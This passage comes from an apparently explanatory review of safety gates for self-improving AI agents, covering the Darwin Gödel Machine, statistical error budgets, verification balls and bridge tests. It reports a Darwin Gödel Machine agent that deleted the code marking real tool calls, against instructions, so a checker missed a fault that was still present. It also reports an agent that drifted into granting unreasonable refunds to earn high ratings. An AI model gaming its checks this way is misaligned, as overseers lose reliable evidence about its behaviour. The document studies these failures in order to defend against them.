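In the customer-service test, safety stayed stable for much longer and then collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with good ratings. The test used only ten queries every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain. But an audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, and neither would one halfway through the 2,000 MEMIT edits.

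The workflow test shows how optimising for one ability can remove another. Over 20 iterations, a program called AFlow improved how Qwen2.5-72B solved harmless coding problems. The best resulting workflow generated three answers and chose among them, and refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step may explain most of this drop. If it always picks a full answer over a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which would happen about 4.8% of the time (0.363³) if the attempts were independent. They probably were not, so this is a rough estimate, but Shao and colleagues did find that the selection step favoured more detailed answers even when they were more harmful.

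In their tool test, agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of cases were unsafe. This test is less informative about drift because two tasks are too few to show whether the risk grows with further reuse.

### An agent that disabled its own check

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each iteration, an agent from the archive studies its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's. The language model inside the agent stays frozen, and agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or keeping descendants.

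After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the original. The archive helped because the system could return to any earlier version, including the first. A variant that always built on the latest working version did worse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This rating takes in more than the next step, but it still relies on the measured score.

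In a separate run of 150 iterations, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in which the language model wrote invented tool calls and results as plain text instead of using its tools. The agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call, so the checker could detect an imitated call when the markers appeared in the model's own text. The highest possible score was 2.

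One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications to the original. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the checker could not detect the fault, which was still there.

Hiding the checker's code made this kind of gaming less frequent but did not prevent it, because the agent changed the evidence that the checker relied on, not the checker itself. The logs and measurements that feed the gate therefore have to be kept out of the agent's reach, along with the gate. Limiting the number of modifications would hardly have helped, since two were enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest building in a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest, as Gandhi's friend does for him.

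## Gates with a lifetime error budget for self-modification

A gate can approve bad changes by mistake even when the agent can't tamper with it, and an agent may propose thousands of changes, each a new chance for error. A lifetime error budget limits the probability that the gate ever accepts a bad change, however many the agent proposes.

### How a Statistical Gödel Machine tests a change

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. The procedure has five steps:

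1. The agent proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The gate freezes one candidate, the incumbent, the score and the test.
3. It opens attempt number k and deducts an error allowance αₖ from the budget before it sees any results.
4. It scores the candidate and the incumbent on the same fresh examples, and accepts the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough at level αₖ.
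5. It records the attempt, and the agent continues from whichever version is now in use.

Failed attempts count too, and their allowances never return to the budget.

One suitable test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary wealth. For each example, it subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's to get a difference X between −1 and 1, then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction it bets. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected wealth never rises above 1, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. The gate accepts the candidate if the wealth reaches 1/αₖ, and it can check this after every example without raising the error probability above αₖ.

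### Why the total risk stays below δ

Let Hₖ be the event that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and Aₖ the event that the gate accepts it. A valid test makes the probability that both happen at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which is the union bound, so

P(any wrong acceptance) ≤ Σ P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ Σ αₖ ≤ δ.

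The attempts need not be independent, so the agent can use earlier results to choose its next proposal. But each test has to be valid given everything that happened before it.

Wu and colleagues suggest αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)], a form of alpha-spending for a sequence with no fixed end. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the first K allowances add up to δ·(1 − 1/(K+1)). For δ = 0.05:

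| Attempt | Allowance | Total spent | Wealth needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.033 | 120 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 0.038 | 240 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 0.049 | 32,800 |

The guarantee covers the system's whole life only if the count never restarts. A developer who opened a new 5% budget every year could guarantee only that total risk after ten years was at most 50%.

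### No tolerance to accumulate

Wu and colleagues' gate requires a strict improvement, so it has no margin that could let small losses add up, as in bio-creep. The score can fall only if the gate wrongly accepts a change, and the error budget limits that risk across all changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises the score, so the incumbent never scores below the original, even though the gate compares each candidate only with the latest version.

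A lifetime error budget limits drift in one direction on one measure. Anything the score leaves out can still change, and the chain of programs that got faster while solving fewer tasks would pass such a gate without any wrong acceptances. The budget also limits how likely a wrong acceptance is, but not how much damage one does.

### What the budget prevented in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on a small numerical problem. A program estimated 36 integrals, and each proposal changed how finely the program divided the range of integration. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposals and compared four rules. Three of the rules first screened proposals on eight comparisons, and two of those then ran a confirmation test on fresh samples. The fourth rule rejected every proposal without testing it.

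| Rule | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Integrals solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation with a 5% lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation clearly helped, but the lifetime budget had only drawbacks here. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy requirement, even screening alone never wrongly accepted a change, and all three rules that accepted changes ended with the same score.

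The budget did reduce wrong acceptances in a second set of simulations, where proposals could help, harm or have no effect. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs had a wrong acceptance with ordinary confirmation, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% with the budget. But 98.7% to 100% of this reduction came from runs whose only wrong acceptances were changes with no effect. Ordinary confirmation accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000 in each setting. The budget also blocked useful changes, so the final score was lower in all four settings. With the weakest improvements, the score averaged 0.03 with the budget and 0.12 with ordinary confirmation.

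These runs were too short to show why a lifetime budget is useful. Each had about 12 proposals with no effect, of which about four passed the screen. With ordinary confirmation, the test approved roughly 1% of those that passed, well below the permitted 5%, and these approvals made up nearly all the wrong acceptances. At the same rate, more than 60% of runs with 1,000 proposals would have at least one wrong acceptance. The lifetime budget would still keep that share to 5% or less.

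Wu and colleagues ran an even shorter test on a real learning system. They trained an image classifier, then applied the gate to two further rounds of training. The gate accepted the first candidate, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws. It rejected the second, which had gained 0.4 points on development data but lost 0.02 points on the fresh draws. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions. In the 2026 revision of the paper, they stopped counting several of their original experiments as certified improvements because the published data did not support the acceptances.

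### The price in missed improvements

As the allowances shrink, the gate needs stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues calculated how often the gate would accept a weak improvement, one that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, if it could make at most 512 comparisons. They also calculated the highest acceptance rate any test could reach with the same data and error allowance.

| Error allowance | Chance of acceptance | Best possible test |
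|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, attempt 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, attempt 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Budget, attempt 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, attempt 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help, but by the tenth attempt even the best one would miss the improvement about 85% of the time.

More data would help further. Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple test with a fixed sample size shows that about 1,800 comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the 5% level. With the budget, about 3,300 are enough at the tenth attempt and 5,800 at the thousandth. For a developer who can keep collecting data, the number of comparisons needed therefore rises slowly. Wu and colleagues prove that if every attempt has the same cap on comparisons like these, the gate will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, though their bound is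 far too loose to predict when it will stop accepting them.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues against a lifetime correction because a correction across rounds was so cautious in its experiments that it sometimes missed a real improvement. PACE instead tests each change to an agent's prompt at the 5% level and does not limit the total risk. In experiments with small Qwen models where no real improvement was available, the common rule of keeping any change that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. However, PACE's guarantee still allows up to 50 wrong acceptances on average from 1,000 bad candidates. ZayxShawn also objects that alpha-spending requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but schedules like δ/[k(k+1)] do not.

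Developers can also reduce the number of scores needed for each decision. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that tests a batch of candidates against one set of incumbent scores, reuses results from earlier rounds and stops as soon as the answer is clear. In six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own system prompt, the gate needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. The error allowances for all rounds still add up to a fixed total. However, the guarantee covers only a fixed set of tasks, so the model could improve on those tasks without improving on others.

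### When bounded risk means bounded progress

A gate could keep its total risk low by rejecting every change. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks when a gate can bound its total risk and still accept useful changes indefinitely. "Useful" here means only "safe", because the theory does not measure how much a change helps. The total risk is the sum over all steps of FPRₙ, the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n. The total useful acceptance is the sum of TPRₙ, the probability that the gate accepts a safe change at step n.

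Suppose the gate is a classifier that judges each change by certain features, and that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any features a safe change might have could also belong to an unsafe one. Let R be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed features are for a safe change than for an unsafe one. TPRₙ is then the average over unsafe changes of R, counting rejected changes as zero. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives for any a > 1

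TPRₙ ≤ (E[Rᵃ])^(1/a) · FPRₙ^((a−1)/a) = C · FPRₙ^β,

where the average E is over unsafe changes, β = (a − 1)/a is less than 1, and C depends only on the overlap and on a.

Suppose the risk follows a power law, FPRₙ ≤ c/nᵖ with p > 1, which makes the total risk finite. Then TPRₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ), and the sum of these terms is finite if pβ > 1. This condition can be met by choosing some a above p/(p − 1) for which E[Rᵃ] is finite. If such an a exists, the expected number of safe changes accepted over an unlimited run is also finite. For example, suppose the features follow two Gaussians one standard deviation apart and FPRₙ = 0.01/n². The total risk is about 1.6%, and the best possible classifier would accept only about 0.25 safe changes on average over an unlimited run, even if every proposal were safe.

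For a finite run of N steps with total risk B, the best classifier spreads the risk evenly. Its total useful acceptance is

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Δ is the distance between the two Gaussians in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. With a million steps, B = 1 and Δ = 1, this comes to 87. Scrivens contrasts it with 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe.

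The gap between 500,000 and 87 depends on assuming that the verifier can prove half of all proposals safe and that the classifier's Δ stays at 1 throughout the run. If Δ reflects noise in independent test results, it grows with the square root of the amount of data. With about 23 times as much data per decision, the classifier would have Δ = 4.75, and the same formula would give 500,000. The limit matters most for gates that can't get better evidence about each change, and Wu and colleagues' gate eventually stops accepting changes under the same condition. A total risk of 1 is also very lenient, because the union bound then guarantees nothing.

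Scrivens lists several exceptions:

- Some safe changes may have features that no unsafe change has.
- The possible changes may come from a discrete set, which a gate might learn to classify perfectly.
- The risk may shrink more slowly than a power law but still have a finite sum, as with 1/(n·ln²n). The best classifier can then accept safe changes indefinitely, though the formula for finite runs still applies.
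- The run may be short enough for the permitted number of acceptances to suffice.

The main theorem also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same throughout the run. An extension allows them to vary but requires the risk to shrink faster.

### Proving that a neighbourhood is safe

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version θ₀ that has passed a safety check with margin m. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the safety measure can change per unit of distance in the weights. It accepts a new version θ if

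‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The safety measure then changes by less than m, so every accepted version is safe on the situations the check covers.

Since θ₀ stays fixed, the weights remain within m/L of it after any number of accepted updates, even half a million. This bounds total drift, but it also limits progress, because the verifier accepts no weights outside that small ball.

The ball is also a yes-or-no rule based on a feature, the distance from θ₀. The theorem does not apply to it because the theorem assumes overlap between safe and unsafe changes, and no unsafe change lies within the ball. The same is true of any gate with information that separates some safe changes from all unsafe ones, whether its developer calls it a classifier or a verifier.

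Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compared the ball with 18 classifiers on a small controller with 240 parameters. None of the classifiers kept risk bounded while continuing to accept changes. But nearly all of them used a fixed threshold, so their risk would have added up even if the theorem were false. The ball accepted essentially none of the changes at the size the classifiers had judged, and it accepted at least half only when the changes were about 30 times smaller.

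Scrivens fine-tuned GPT-2 with a rank-4 adapter of 147,456 weights and defined safety as a perplexity below 32.6, twice the fine-tuned model's 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 changes outside it, so the gate would have rejected many safe changes. The gate's estimated chance of accepting a safe change was 35.2%.

This is weak evidence for the method. Fifty safe samples are compatible with an unsafe share of almost 6%. Scrivens estimated L from random probes instead of proving it, and the measure doesn't capture harmful behaviour. The stated margin and L give a radius of about 97, but the test capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the adapter's weight vector, so it did not check whether m/L finds the boundary of the safe region.

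The developer can move beyond one ball by fully re-checking the latest version and drawing a new ball around it, which Scrivens calls ball chaining. This moves the reference point, but each new centre has to pass the original safety standard, not just resemble its predecessor. On a simulated robot arm, ten balls let the controller travel about 17 times the first ball's radius without a false acceptance. When Scrivens added obstacles, one of five runs had six false acceptances, and in a typical run the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001.

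Chaining bounds the risk only on what the full check measures, so the full check also has to be good enough. During 200 steps of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a check with ten harmful prompts passed all 42 times. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checks failed, and so did the final model.

### Replacing a reference without losing count

A fixed reference eventually goes out of date, and replacing it can restart the drift it was meant to prevent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a way to track this drift. A candidate must beat the incumbent by a set amount on at least one main objective and be at most ε worse than a fixed reference on every protected capability. The developer can replace the reference only after a bridge test on fresh data shows that the new one is at most ρ worse than the old one.

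Let Q be the score on one protected capability, A⁽⁰⁾ the original reference, A⁽ᴷ⁾ the reference after K replacements, and A the agent now in use. The total change splits into steps whose intermediate terms cancel:

Q(A) − Q(A⁽⁰⁾) = [Q(A) − Q(A⁽ᴷ⁾)] + [Q(A⁽ᴷ⁾) − Q(A⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾)] + … + [Q(A⁽¹⁾) − Q(A⁽⁰⁾)].

The first bracket is at least −ε, and each of the others is at least −ρₖ, where ρₖ is the tolerance of its bridge test. The total loss is therefore at most ε + ρ₁ + … + ρ_K.

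Suppose the original reference scores 90% on a protected capability, ε is one percentage point, and the developer replaces the reference four times. Without bridge tests, each new reference could be an accepted agent that scores one point below the last. The table compares this case with one that uses bridge tests with a tolerance of a quarter of a point.

| Replacements | Largest loss without bridge tests | Largest loss with bridge tests | Lowest score with bridge tests |
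|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 89.00% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 88.75% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 88.50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 88.25% |
| 4 | 5 | 2.00 | 88.00% |

Bridge tests lower the limit in this example only because ρ is smaller than ε. The limit still rises with every replacement and reaches six points after the 20th. As with other step limits, the total loss stays bounded only if the tolerances have a finite sum. If the tolerances halve each time, starting at a quarter of a point, the loss never exceeds 1.5 points.

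The tests can also be wrong, so Lonkar numbers every candidate test and bridge test in one shared sequence that never resets. Each test's error allowance shrinks with the square of its number, and the allowances add up to a fixed total. The method also corrects for an automated evaluator that is biased towards new candidates by comparing some of its scores with those of a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people. The method uses large samples. With three measures and a target gap of 0.1, a sufficient sample for one measure is about 85,000 observations for the first test in the sequence and 232,000 for the hundredth.

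Lonkar tested the gates in simulation, not on a real agent, and did not simulate replacing the reference. When the simulated evaluator overrated candidates by 0.25, a gate without the correction accepted a harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the corrected gate never accepted one. The corrected gate accepted only 66% of the beneficial changes with 5,000 observations per sample, but all of them with 20,000.

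### Adding up guaranteed gains

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* separates tasks the agent used to fail from those it used to complete. Its first rule requires a minimum gain from the failed tasks and limits the average change, up or down, on the successful ones. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks. If an update's gains on those tasks add at least eight percentage points to the overall success rate, and success on the other 70% changes by at most five points on average, the overall gain is at least 8 − 0.7 × 5 = 4.5 points. The rule accepts the update only if this guaranteed gain stays positive after subtracting allowances for measurement error.

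If the error probabilities add up to at most β over the whole run, the final agent beats the original by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains, with probability at least 1 − β. This guarantee is stronger than Wu and colleagues', which is only that the score does not fall.

The theory also bounds how far performance on individual tasks can drift from the original, but that bound soon becomes useless. With the figures above and no measurement error, it exceeds 100 percentage points at the third update.

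The rule also limits how far an agent can improve, because it counts the full permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss. An agent that succeeds on 96% of tasks can gain at most four points, but the rule requires a gain of more than 4.8. A second rule subtracts an estimate of each candidate's actual losses instead, which allows further progress, but smaller gains still take more data to confirm.

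Gates often missed improvements in the paper's test on data science programming problems. In repeated evaluations of three groups of 96 modifications, 26% to 39% of each group appeared to meet the target. A gate that used 48 validation tasks per setting approved only two of the 288 modifications.

### What the guarantees assume

Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data, the test code and the record of spent allowances in a protected layer that the agent cannot change. This restricts self-modification, because the agent may rewrite the system under test but not its verifier. Developers who want to replace the verifier need a separate argument that the new one is valid, and they must carry forward the risk already spent.

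The objective also has to stay fixed. Suppose a developer alternates between judging updates on speed and on accuracy, and each accepted update gains one point on the measure being used but loses two on the other. After two updates, both measures are one point lower, and after 20 they are ten points lower. Yet every update the gate accepted was a strict improvement on the measure used to judge it, and no test gave a wrong result.

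Finally, the test data must be fresh and representative of the cases that matter. Wu and colleagues show that a gate can draw new random examples from the same fixed pool for every attempt, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. When Lonkar's simulation estimated the evaluator's bias from unrepresentative data, the gate accepted a harmful change in all 3,000 runs.

An agent can also change the tasks it meets, for example by attracting different users. The harness theory subtracts the cumulative shift in the task distribution from the guaranteed gain, which requires a bound on that shift. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds Wu and colleagues' error budget into an agent whose changes alter the distribution used to judge them. It adds a correction for this effect but does not prove that the combined system is safe.
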